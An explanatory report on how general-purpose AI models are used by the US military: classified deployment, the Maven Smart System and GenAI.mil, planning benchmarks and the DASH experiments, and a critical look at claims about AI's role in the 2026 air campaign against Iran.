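# General-purpose AI in war: planning, supply, drones, weapons research, cyber and information operations

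## What is general-purpose AI, and how do armed forces get to use it?

General-purpose AI means AI systems that are not trained for a single task and can be used for many. Most are large language models ("models" for short), which developers train on very large amounts of text until they can continue almost any passage plausibly. This lets them answer questions, summarise reports, write computer code and draft plans, because each of these tasks amounts to producing the text that should come next. ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Grok (xAI), all from American companies, run on large language models. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Their developers mostly keep them on computers they control or at cloud companies they work with. Some developers instead publish a model's trained parameters, the numbers set during training. Anyone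 with the hardware can then run and alter this open-weight model without asking the developer.

A model by itself produces only text. Engineers turn it into an agent by connecting it to software tools such as a search engine, a database or a mapping program. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. An agent can work through a long task this way without a person directing each step.

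Nobody designed general-purpose AI for war. Armed forces already had AI, but each system was built for one job. The standard example is Project Maven, which Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, started in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone surveillance footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Google, the first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, an American data-software company, took over.

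Image-recognition software like Maven's learns from pictures that people have labelled, millions of them in this case. The software draws a box around an object in a new frame and assigns it a category, such as a type of vehicle. It cannot explain what the vehicle is doing there or write the report about it, and it needs new labelled pictures and more training to recognise a new category. A language model takes instructions in ordinary English, so a staff officer can have the same model summarise an interrogation in the morning and draft a fuel request in the afternoon. This flexibility makes the model harder to test. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, point out that the older systems do one task and stay fixed, so a military could test them once and then field them. Generative models do many tasks and change all the time, so one round of tests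 is no longer enough to show whether they work.

Three military terms help show where such a model might fit. Command and control is the directing of forces, and covers the commander's authority as well as the staff, communications and software used to send orders and receive reports. A course of action is a candidate plan that sets out which forces do what, where, when and for what purpose. Staffs usually draw up several and the commander picks one. The targeting cycle, also called the kill chain, runs from finding and identifying a target through choosing and striking it to assessing the damage. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, lists the parts of that cycle in which AI tools now assist, including merging intelligence from many sources, tracking objects and people, creating and ranking courses of action, matching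 weapons to targets, and estimating harm to civilians.

General-purpose AI could contribute to a war in five ways: planning operations, including the choice of targets, which gets most of the attention; moving and supplying forces; building and controlling drones; developing weapons; and conducting cyber and information operations. Public chatbots are of little use for much of this work because the material is secret and the chatbots are accessed over the internet.

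### From a public chatbot to a headquarters

When a civilian types a question into ChatGPT, the text goes to a data centre outside the user's control. The military may not send classified text to such a data centre, so it has to run a copy of the model inside its own protected networks. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) grades cloud computing environments by "Impact Level". *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) explains that Level 5 is the highest grade for sensitive but unclassified data. Classified data needs a higher grade. Each piece of software also needs a security approval, called an authority to operate, which can take up to 18 months according to *Cameron Stanley*, an Executive Gov report on remarks by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

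Fortune (2026) described a handful of infrastructure companies that make commercial models usable on secret data. Nicolas Chaillan, founder of one of them, Ask Sage, estimated the market at about $2 billion, though he stands to benefit if it looks large. The number of frontier AI vendors with clearance for the Pentagon's highest-classification networks rose from one to eight on 1 May 2026, according to Kane and Chaudhry.

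A model on a classified network still has only the general knowledge from its training, so it can't tell a user where a given battalion is this morning. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short. When a user asks a question, search software finds relevant passages in the military's documents and gives them to the model with the question, and the model writes an answer from them. The model's parameters don't change, so they retain nothing from the documents. The News' *Can AI protect classified data?* compares the arrangement to a secure room and quotes the head of one supplier on its main attraction, which is that analysts can retrieve only what their job entitles them to see.

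The Pentagon is doing this with its own policies. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is connecting the department's chatbot portal to GAMECHANGER, a search engine that holds more than 50,000 defense policy documents. But retrieval works only as well as the material it draws on. In the same News article, Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a catch-22 in which too much data in the system is a security risk and too little makes the tool less effective.

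With retrieval alone, a model can tell an officer what documents contain. It becomes an agent when it can also use software tools to query a live database, fill in a form or pass a task to another program, which requires an interface to each of those systems. The most ambitious US attempt is Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for a commander within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the system does not itself select or strike targets. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War; only Congress can change the legal name.) The announcement, made at launch, describes intentions and gives no test results.

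The last step, which an armed force can skip, is further training on military material. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon planned to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* explains that until then the models could process such data but could not be trained on it. Under the plan, a copy of a model would be trained in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. A trial on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, would come first.

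Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* suggests that training a model on military data, rather than relying on retrieval alone, could produce more accurate and detailed answers when a situation resembles past ones that never became public. However, experts cited in Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole modelli AI addestrati con dati militari* warn that the model may reveal what it learned to staff who lack the necessary clearance. Retrieval software can check each document against the user's permissions before the model sees it. Nobody can check a model's parameters this way, because a fact learned in training is not stored in a single, labelled place. A leak to outsiders is less likely because the systems have no internet connection.

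The plan also needs computing hardware. In September 2026, James Mazol, deputy undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, said that the department cannot train a model on a classified data set in commercial data centres (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He wants Congress to fund "AI Arsenal", a programme of government-owned, contractor-run data centres.

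### The Maven Smart System

US personnel use frontier models mainly through two products. The one closer to the fighting is the Maven Smart System, a command platform that Palantir built out of Project Maven. Based on public demonstrations described by Tom's Hardware, it draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Image recognition puts yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another tool proposes which aircraft or other weapon to assign to each target, and with which munition. Palantir connects other companies' language models to the platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud, so staff can use both the older and newer kinds of AI on the same screen.

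Maven's results can't be credited to language models alone, because image recognition and ordinary software for moving and combining data may have produced much of them. The system does handle a lot of text, about 6 million pages a day for intelligence and operations, according to officials cited in Terrill (2026), *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

The models inside Maven can be replaced. Maven was using Claude when the US campaign against Iran began in February 2026, but the Pentagon switched it to other models after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that the Maven part of the move had finished months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

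The use of Maven has spread well beyond targeting. The department now uses it on supply, readiness and budget data, and the Marine Corps has replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application. Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (see also Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

Mazol put the number of Maven users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September. These counts are uncertain. In March, Tom's Hardware still gave just over 20,000 "active" users, which may be an older figure or a stricter one. The Marine Corps reports that about 5,500 marines used the system in one month last summer, when its licence covered only selected units on one secret network. Under a new licence, in force since 1 October, every Marine command, including the reserves, can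 use Maven on any network the user is permitted to access.

### GenAI.mil and the AI Acceleration Strategy

The other product, GenAI.mil, is much simpler. The Pentagon launched this portal in December 2025 so that its roughly three million military and civilian staff and contractors could use commercial chatbots on sensitive but unclassified material. Google's Gemini was available first, and ChatGPT Mil, a government version of OpenAI's product, and Grok followed on 31 August 2026. Users can chat, upload files, have the model retrieve passages from their own documents and run longer research queries, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). The department recommends ChatGPT Mil for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that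 early users mostly wrote memos, slides and award packages with the portal, and that one official called it a collection of "stovepiped commercial products".

GenAI.mil is also one of seven "Pace-Setting Projects" in the AI Acceleration Strategy, a six-page memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force. He ordered his staff to arrange for new models to reach users within 30 days of their public release, and to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services so that a supplier's usage rules would not bind the military. He also created a board that can waive internal requirements that slow adoption. Hegseth writes that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

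| Project | Field | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Competitions in which elite units and technology companies try out ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | Agents for battle management and decisions, from campaign planning to the strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Faster and better simulation |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
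| Project Grant | Intelligence | Deterrence through changing pressure in place of fixed postures |
| GenAI.mil | Administration | Frontier models for all staff, at every classification level |
| Enterprise Agents | Administration | A method for building agents that handle office work |

Each project was to give a first demonstration, with the military users who would take it over, within six months, by 9 July. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed this deadline and had made no statement on how the projects stood. The claim that it made no statement is too strong, because the department announced Agent Network on 25 June (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*) and had scheduled a Swarm Forge event with 25 companies in Florida for 22 to 26 June (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm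 Forge Initiative*). GenAI.mil was already running. However, announcing a launch does not meet the requirement for a demonstration, and evidence is lacking that all seven projects showed working results to their users by July.

### How much of this is real use?

Official user figures for GenAI.mil have risen steeply. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* claimed a million users within two months of launch. By June 2026, Michael was saying that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day", up from 80,000 AI users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). The newest claim is more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

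Most people seem to use the tool now and then rather than "every day". In May the department counted 1.3 million users and a little over 57 million prompts since launch, or about 44 prompts per user in more than five months. For someone who joined at the start, that is about one prompt every four days. Many joined later, so the true rate is somewhat higher. Some of the use is also compulsory. One official told DefenseScoop that staff may not bring a product into the office unless they have run it through AI at least once.

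Another official in the same September article by Vincent warned against overselling. The official pays for Claude privately and claims to do in 20 minutes at home what would take four hours on government systems. The official gave three reasons: GenAI.mil has no programming interface through which other software can call the model, the official cannot build agents there, and the model has no access to the official's inbox. That same week, Stanley told a conference that the portal delivered "the full user experience".

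The complaint about agents seems to conflict with other official numbers. The CDAO counts hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil, and Stanley said at the end of June that there were more than 100,000 custom ones, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. The two sides probably mean different things by "agent". A chatbot with saved instructions and a few attached files can be counted as a custom agent in a usage report, whereas the official seems to mean a program that can access mail, calendars and databases and act in them. The twelvefold difference in speed is one anonymous person's estimate, not based on measurement, and it concerns office work on the unclassified portal. Maven users, whose models work with live operational data, may have a quite different experience.

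## Can it plan a military operation?

A headquarters plans largely in writing. Its staff reads reports and an order from the level above, then writes an order for the units below. Language models are good at this and can draft a plausible plan in seconds, but showing that the plan would succeed is much harder.

### What a model can do at each step

The staff starts with mission analysis, which defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. It needs the higher headquarters' order, the intelligence picture, a list of available forces and the commander's guidance. From these it works out its tasks, the limits on what it may do, the facts it can rely on and what the commander still has to find out. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a design from South Korea's defence research community, proposes using a language model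 for much of this step. Military orders follow a fixed layout, with sections on the situation, mission, execution, supply and communications, so a model can extract the stated tasks. Unstated tasks are harder to identify. For example, an order to take a hill may also require the unit to secure the road to it.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested this step by giving twenty models ten invented crises. For each crisis, the model received ten to twelve documents in the style of a real staff packet, some of them incomplete or contradictory, and had to write a brief of at most 3,000 words. Another model graded the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements written by experts. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of the requirements.

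The models did best when a single document stated the answer. They included it 58% of the time, compared with 33% when they had to infer it. Six in ten failures were omissions. For example, one packet named seven partner governments, but the brief mentioned only "willing regional partners", a phrase that is easy to overlook but too vague for a staff to plan with. Each brief also contained three to five of the mistakes that the experts had listed in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably help.

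We can't tell from the 62% whether the models are worse than a human staff, because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no briefs written by people to compare them with. A planning team needs a week or more to produce each one. The grading was also open to dispute, and the four military planners who checked it split evenly on 26 of 190 verdicts. An officer has to step in where the models scored lowest, which was on identifying the information that the commander still needs (31%) and the decisions that lie ahead (38%).

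Next, the staff drafts courses of action (CoAs). To do this, a model needs data on the usable routes, the enemy's positions and the forces at hand. Park and colleagues think current AI can generate "all possible CoA options" from such data, but they don't test this claim. A commander would also have little use for such a list, because it could include ten versions of the same plan that differ only in the hour the tanks cross a bridge. An officer has to decide which options differ in substance and how much risk the objective is worth.

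The staff then tests each course of action against the enemy's likely response, which requires an estimate of where the enemy is, including units that nobody has seen. In the South Korean design, a model trained on enemy doctrine estimates where these unseen units are. If the doctrine puts command posts on high ground and artillery behind hills, the model searches the real terrain for such places. It marks estimated positions with dashed lines and confirmed units with solid ones. AI trained on the same doctrine also proposes the enemy's moves. This works as long as the enemy follows its doctrine. An intelligence officer has to judge whether it will, and whether the staff should prepare for a less likely but more dangerous response.

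Simulated battles produce tables of losses and hit rates, which a language model can turn into a comparison. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, tried this at China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company. They ran a scenario in five variants, ten times each, and had open-weight models write the reports, which took about one to five minutes. The models worked in several steps and left the calculations and charts to ordinary software. With the largest model, this method raised human graders' marks for a report on repeated trials from 6.0 to 7.8 out of 10. However, only three people graded the reports, and layout counted for a fifth of the mark.

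The commander still has to choose between plans, for example one with an 80% chance of success and heavy losses and another with a 65% chance and light losses. The choice depends on whether the higher chance of success justifies the extra losses, which no simulation can determine.

A model is probably best suited to writing the orders. Hans, Ustun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios*, built a prototype with the US Army's staff college that drafts parts of orders for training exercises. They think a model can write the section on movement and manoeuvre by itself if its inputs are correct. They think a person should check the model's prediction of where each unit will be at each hour. When a part depends on subjective or creative choices, they want people to decide and the model only to suggest options.

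### How to build a planning system

Goecks and Waytowich's *COA-GPT* (2024) describes an early system that gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo extracts from military doctrine, along with the mission in text and images. The model returned courses of action for the commander to review. The researchers tested the plans in a militarised version of StarCraft II, a strategy video game, and compared them with those of a human expert and of programs that learn by playing repeatedly. They reported that COA-GPT produced sound plans more quickly and could revise them during the mission. The demonstration was useful, but a video game leaves out most of what makes a real operation difficult.

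A fuller planning system connects a model to a simulator in a loop:

1. Ordinary software puts the order, relevant doctrine, map data and current lists of units and supplies into the prompt.
2. The model drafts a plan in a format that other software can read, for example a table of which unit moves where and when.
3. The simulator moves the units across a digital map, applies rules for speed, fuel and combat, and records the outcome.
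4. The model receives the outcome as text and revises the plan. The loop repeats until a plan passes or time runs out.
5. An officer examines the plans that passed.

Models have particular trouble with maps. When Hans and colleagues described terrain to a model in words, it often misread the layout and confused directions. Large, detailed map images overwhelmed it with irrelevant features. They therefore gave the model a separate tool that draws a simple map with only the features relevant to the question. The tool also turns the terrain into a network of points and lists the routes between them, so the model can compare routes that exist.

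The choice of score matters too, because the loop will favour plans that the simulator scores highly. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of models on military decisions, warns that scoring plans by enemy casualties or ground gained risks repeating the mistakes of attrition warfare. With such a score, the loop could rank a bloody frontal attack above a detour that makes the enemy withdraw.

### An example: two places to cross a river

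Suppose a commander wants thirty tanks in a town across a river within ten hours. Each tank weighs 65 tonnes and has fuel for 100 kilometres. The northern route is 40 kilometres long and crosses a road bridge with a limit of 50 tonnes. The southern route is 120 kilometres long, 70 before the river and 50 after it, and crosses a floating bridge that carries 80 tonnes.

The model's first draft sends the tanks north by the short route, but they are 15 tonnes too heavy for the bridge. A tired officer might well approve the plan because the reasons given for it are sensible. The route saves fuel, preserves surprise and gives the enemy little time to react. The simulator compares each vehicle's weight with the bridge's limit, stops the column at the river and returns the reason to the model.

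The second draft uses the southern bridge, but in the simulator the tanks run out of fuel 20 kilometres short of the town. The third draft adds a refuelling stop at the river. The drive takes six hours at 20 kilometres per hour, and refuelling and crossing take an hour each, so the tanks arrive after eight hours and the plan passes.

Catching these errors took only simple arithmetic, but somebody had to program the checks and enter the right numbers. If the bridge's load rating is out of date, the simulator will approve a plan that fails in reality. A less detailed simulator could also approve the first draft. Park and colleagues explain that simulations of large formations usually show each unit as a symbol on a grid with a single number for its combat power. Such a simulation has no individual tank weights to check.

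### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared planning software with its own personnel in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software developers get about two weeks to build their tools and try them with military operators. The first experiment took place in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The Air Force claimed that AI made planning seven times faster in that experiment without adding mistakes.

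In the summer of 2025, DASH-2 had the narrow task of choosing the best available weapon for a known target. Six company teams and one Air Force team took part. Major General Robert Claude (no connection with the AI model) said that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people needed about 16 minutes for three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from this that the software was 400 times faster per plan. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports a much lower figure of 16 times faster from Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme. The two figures probably measure different things, and neither measures the quality of the plans.

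The official accounts differ in tone on that point. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the Air Force's own report, called the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". Days later the general told reporters that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for cloudy weather, the same type of error as the overloaded bridge. Both accounts could be true if the human plans were also often unworkable.

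In September 2025, DASH-3 gave operators from the United States, Canada and Britain broader problems, such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the DASH-3 results, which were the most favourable so far.

| | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons to targets | Plan responses to varied problems, some involving several services |
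| People | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Software | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under one minute |
| Workable human plans | No percentage in the official report | 48% |
| Workable software plans | "On par" with people; 70% for one tool, which a fix "would have raised" above 90% | 97% for the best tool |

The 97% needs several qualifications. It is the best tool's result, while the 48% is the result for all the people combined. Ohlund told Breaking Defense, in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), that the organisers had deliberately put participants under stress and given them work outside their normal training. One participant was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, but the company behind the best tool had cleaned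 up every spreadsheet and translated the text into a form its software could use, which a headquarters in a war won't always have time to do.

DASH-3 also doesn't show that the developers had fixed the weather problem, because the simulation did not fully include weather and staff added events such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), but one participant described some of the output as "about 80% solutions", a good start that still needed work. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

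It is also unclear how much of the success came from general-purpose AI. The Air Force did not name the companies. Ohlund's warnings about language models that don't know military jargon suggest that some tools used such models, but others may have relied on conventional optimisation software, which is well suited to matching weapons with targets.

Two later rounds have added little evidence about the quality of plans. In May 2026 the Air Force combined several companies' tools in an experiment called MASH. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that data analysis was continuing and that early trends again showed faster decisions. In July the organisers of another DASH round asked teams for tools that recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization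 in Latest DASH Experiment* stresses the operators' workload and the new purchasing model. The Air Force now owns the software that connects the competing tools, and the organisers designed the round so that successful tools could move to classified networks, which would bring them closer to real use.

### Thunderforge and Agent Network

The Pentagon has two larger planning projects. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, announced Thunderforge in March 2025 and chose Scale AI to lead it, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. The plan was to combine language models with simulations and wargames, first for the US commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Thunderforge is meant to help plan for whole theatres of war, a much bigger job than the hour-long problems in DASH. Scale AI's researchers also led the work on MA-Bench, which provides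 evidence that today's models leave large gaps in the first step of such planning.

The other project, Agent Network, is meant to give commanders options within seconds. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) was published three days after the department announced the project, so the "tool" is very likely Agent Network. The headline describes this speed as an aim, and Tucker notes continuing concerns about the power and governance of software agents.

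DASH-2 makes it believable that AI can list options "within seconds" when the data are clean and the target is known, but not that it can produce a theatre plan that quickly. A contract or a launch announcement doesn't prove that a staff plans with the system. Of the American systems discussed so far, only Maven has a record in war, from the 2026 campaign against Iran.

### Does faster planning win battles?

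Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, gives the official argument that US forces "must make decisions faster than any adversary". The side that decides first can act while the other is still reacting to its last move. This argument is clearly right for some tasks. If a missile destroys a runway while aircraft are returning to it, a new plan in one minute is far more useful than one in 19 minutes. Faster mission analysis could also help, because a staff that finishes in two days instead of a week gives the units below it five more days to prepare.

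In many operations, though, drafting takes a small part of the total time. The tanks in the river example need eight hours to reach the town, and faster drafting would not speed up the engineers' building or the fuel deliveries. Cutting drafting from 19 minutes to one would get the tanks there 18 minutes sooner, a saving of less than 4%.

Critics can also object that good intelligence and judgement are scarcer than drafting time. A staff that doesn't know where the enemy's artillery is gains little from ten plans instead of three, since all ten may rest on the same wrong guess. Park and colleagues, who favour automation, concede that errors about the enemy lead to failed manoeuvres and greater risk for the troops. The results from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues strengthen this objection, because the models were weakest at working out what the commander still needs to know.

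Defenders of the tools reasonably answer that intelligence often arrives late, and a staff then needs to redraft its plans quickly. In Henley's account of DASH-3, Ohlund argues that software can explore many courses of action, of which commanders carry out only a few, so that options stay open as the situation changes. A staff could also use the time it saves to find out more about the enemy.

This answer only works if people can check the plans quickly. In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to get through one company's output. The software therefore has to rank the plans and discard most of them, so the officer depends on how well it ranks them as well as on its speed. This is risky because subtle errors, like the infrared weapon, take expertise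 to notice. A staff that has worked out a plan itself also knows the plan's weak points, which helps when it starts to go wrong.

The experiments so far can't show whether faster planning helps win battles, because they compared the speed, number and quality of plans rather than the outcomes of battles. A better test would be a series of wargames between two human staffs of similar skill, in which only one has the planning software and both must find the enemy before they can strike. If the staff with the software won clearly more often, the case for speed would be much stronger. At present that case is convincing for short, well-defined problems with good data, but unproven for planning whole operations.

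## What did it contribute to the 2026 air campaign against Iran?

Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026 alongside Israeli attacks. Two weeks later, Cameron Stanley told a Palantir conference that staff used Maven to merge their intelligence and match units and munitions to targets, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Stanley said Maven also proposed the direction of attack.

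### From detection to strike

The software first has to handle far more data than people can look at. The technology chief of one satellite company estimated that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, recalled that staff once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

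A military can locate and identify a target without a language model. Suppose a satellite photographs a truck-mounted radar outside an Iranian city. Image-recognition software labels the vehicle, ordinary software places it on a map next to a radar signal picked up nearby, and an analyst checks the label.

The model is useful when an officer has thousands of such detections and needs to know which ones matter. The officer can ask in plain English for every air-defence radar near tomorrow's flight route. The model searches the data, reads the reports attached to each result and drafts a ranked list. Klare reports that commanders can request lists of radar stations, missile batteries, communications nodes or senior commanders, ranked by strategic importance. According to CSIS, Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, says models can also find patterns across thousands of detections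 over time. In this example, the model might find that the radar moves between the same three sites.

A ranking by strategic importance is a judgement, not a measurement like range or weight. It depends on the commander's aims, the reports the model received and sometimes how the officer worded the question.

Maven's tool for matching weapons to targets then compares the available aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike. According to The Decoder's summary of press reports, the system also considers how much of each munition is left and how well it worked against similar targets, and assesses the legal grounds for a strike. An officer orders the strike on the same screen. Afterwards, the model can use the damage reports to produce a new target list within minutes.

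In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a person steps in at least twice, to check what the software has detected and to order the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, wrote during the war that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). But RUSI considers the degree of human oversight in Iran unclear. Approval could mean that an intelligence officer and a lawyer spent an hour on a target, or that someone glanced at a list and clicked.

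A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but each review could have lasted much longer because a large headquarters has many reviewers. If each target took one officer half an hour, 42 officers on twelve-hour shifts could review them all in a day. They could also have checked many of the targets before the war. The Pentagon has not published how long reviews took or how many proposed targets officers rejected, so we can't tell how careful the reviews were.

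### The strike figures and who gives them

| Figure | Who gives it | What gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours | Press reports, with unnamed sources for Claude's role | Claude, working inside Maven |
| Over 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets in 96 hours | Stanley, in a sworn statement of June 2026 | Maven's "frontier workflows", with praise for Grok |
| Over 13,000 targets in 38 days | The White House in April, Stanley in May | Maven as a whole |

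These figures overlap, so they can't be added together. They also count different things, since one target may take several munitions.

The evidence for Claude's role comes from unnamed sources. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) refers to two of them, and Responsible Statecraft cites Bloomberg's sources, who also said Claude was central to Maven. The Pentagon was then trying to remove Claude from its systems, so any official who wanted to keep it had a reason to stress how much the war depended on it. We don't know whether the sources had this motive.

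The claim also became stronger as others repeated it. In The Decoder's summary of the Washington Post's report, the system "suggested hundreds of targets" and the military struck roughly 1,000. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets". In The Decoder's version, human analysts could have chosen hundreds of the targets by other means.

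The evidence for Grok's role is a statement that Stanley made under oath, but in a case where the government wanted Grok to look indispensable. The NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, had sued xAI over the gas turbines that power its Colossus 2 data centre. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that Grok was one of only three models suitable for critical operations on secret and top-secret networks, according to E&E News' *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP*.

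Stanley's wording was more careful than the headlines. *Pentagon reveals Musk’s Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) quotes him as writing that Maven "frontier workflows" enabled the 2,000 strikes. He then called the result a testament to the efficiency that Grok's government version made possible. In its motion, as excerpted by BHRRC, a centre that tracks companies' human rights records, the Justice Department restated this as a claim that Grok itself had "enabled" the strikes.

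It is also unclear which 96 hours Stanley meant. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) places them at the start of the war, but Middle East Eye's *US used Musk's Grok AI to deploy 2,000 munitions during Iran war* (2026) notes that the statement gives no dates. If Terrill is right, Grok probably had little to do with these strikes. In March, Palantir's chief executive said that its products were integrated with Anthropic and would "probably" work with other models in the future. Until 1 May, more than three weeks after the 38 days ended, only one frontier vendor had clearance for the most highly classified networks. That same month, Stanley spoke of the suppliers "that we are going to leverage" (DefenseScoop).

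Most likely, the workflows ran on Claude during the strikes and on Grok by the time Stanley wrote his statement, so he credited Grok with Claude's work. Alternatively, Grok could have run on a less secret network, or the 96 hours could have come later. Unless the Pentagon gives the dates and names the model, the 2,000 strikes are poor evidence of what Grok can do.

The 13,000 figure has a clearer origin in a White House count published on 8 April, which included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. The administration had an interest in presenting the campaign as large and lawful. Stanley, whose office runs Maven, repeated the figure in May while warning that the department needed more computing power. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations then described all 13,000 as strikes "conducted with AI assistance". This may be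 true in the sense that they passed through Maven, but it doesn't mean that a language model helped choose each target.

Usage data show that staff relied heavily on the models. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that on its busiest day, Maven processed about 20 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Peak daily volume rose about 45-fold, while overall use rose by only 38% on unclassified networks and 89% on classified ones. Agents and bulk document processing could explain the gap, because they process far more text than chats do. The Pentagon declined to give examples of what the text was used for.

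### Did AI set the pace?

If Stanley's 96 hours were the first of the campaign, the pace of US strikes hardly changed after the first day. US forces would have struck about 1,000 targets that day, another 1,000 over the next three days (roughly 330 a day), and the remaining 11,000 over 34 days (about 320 a day).

According to Kane and Chaudhry, the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* puts the programme's capacity at 5,000 targets in a single day. The campaign averaged 342 a day. If the 5,000 figure is even roughly right, a shortage of proposed targets didn't hold the campaign back. Aircraft, crews, munitions and the number of targets worth hitting are more likely limits. Executive Gov reported that Stanley said the war had shown the need for a better view of munitions stocks.

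Planners probably prepared much of the first day's attack in advance, so a model did not have to find 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the US military's normal air planning cycle takes 72 hours to coordinate aircraft and crews. On that timetable, planners began preparing the first day's flights at least three days earlier, using intelligence gathered before then. AI may have helped with this preparation too.

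CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry write that the pace "more than doubled" that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These comparisons are hard to reconcile if both refer to strikes, because a tenfold increase would imply an earlier limit of about 100 targets a day. The tenfold figure may instead describe how fast staff could process targets.

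There is better evidence that fewer staff are needed. In exercises, about 20 people from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to match the work of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people in 2003. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date this result to 2022, and Claude reached Palantir's classified systems only in late 2024, so the result can't be credited to language models.

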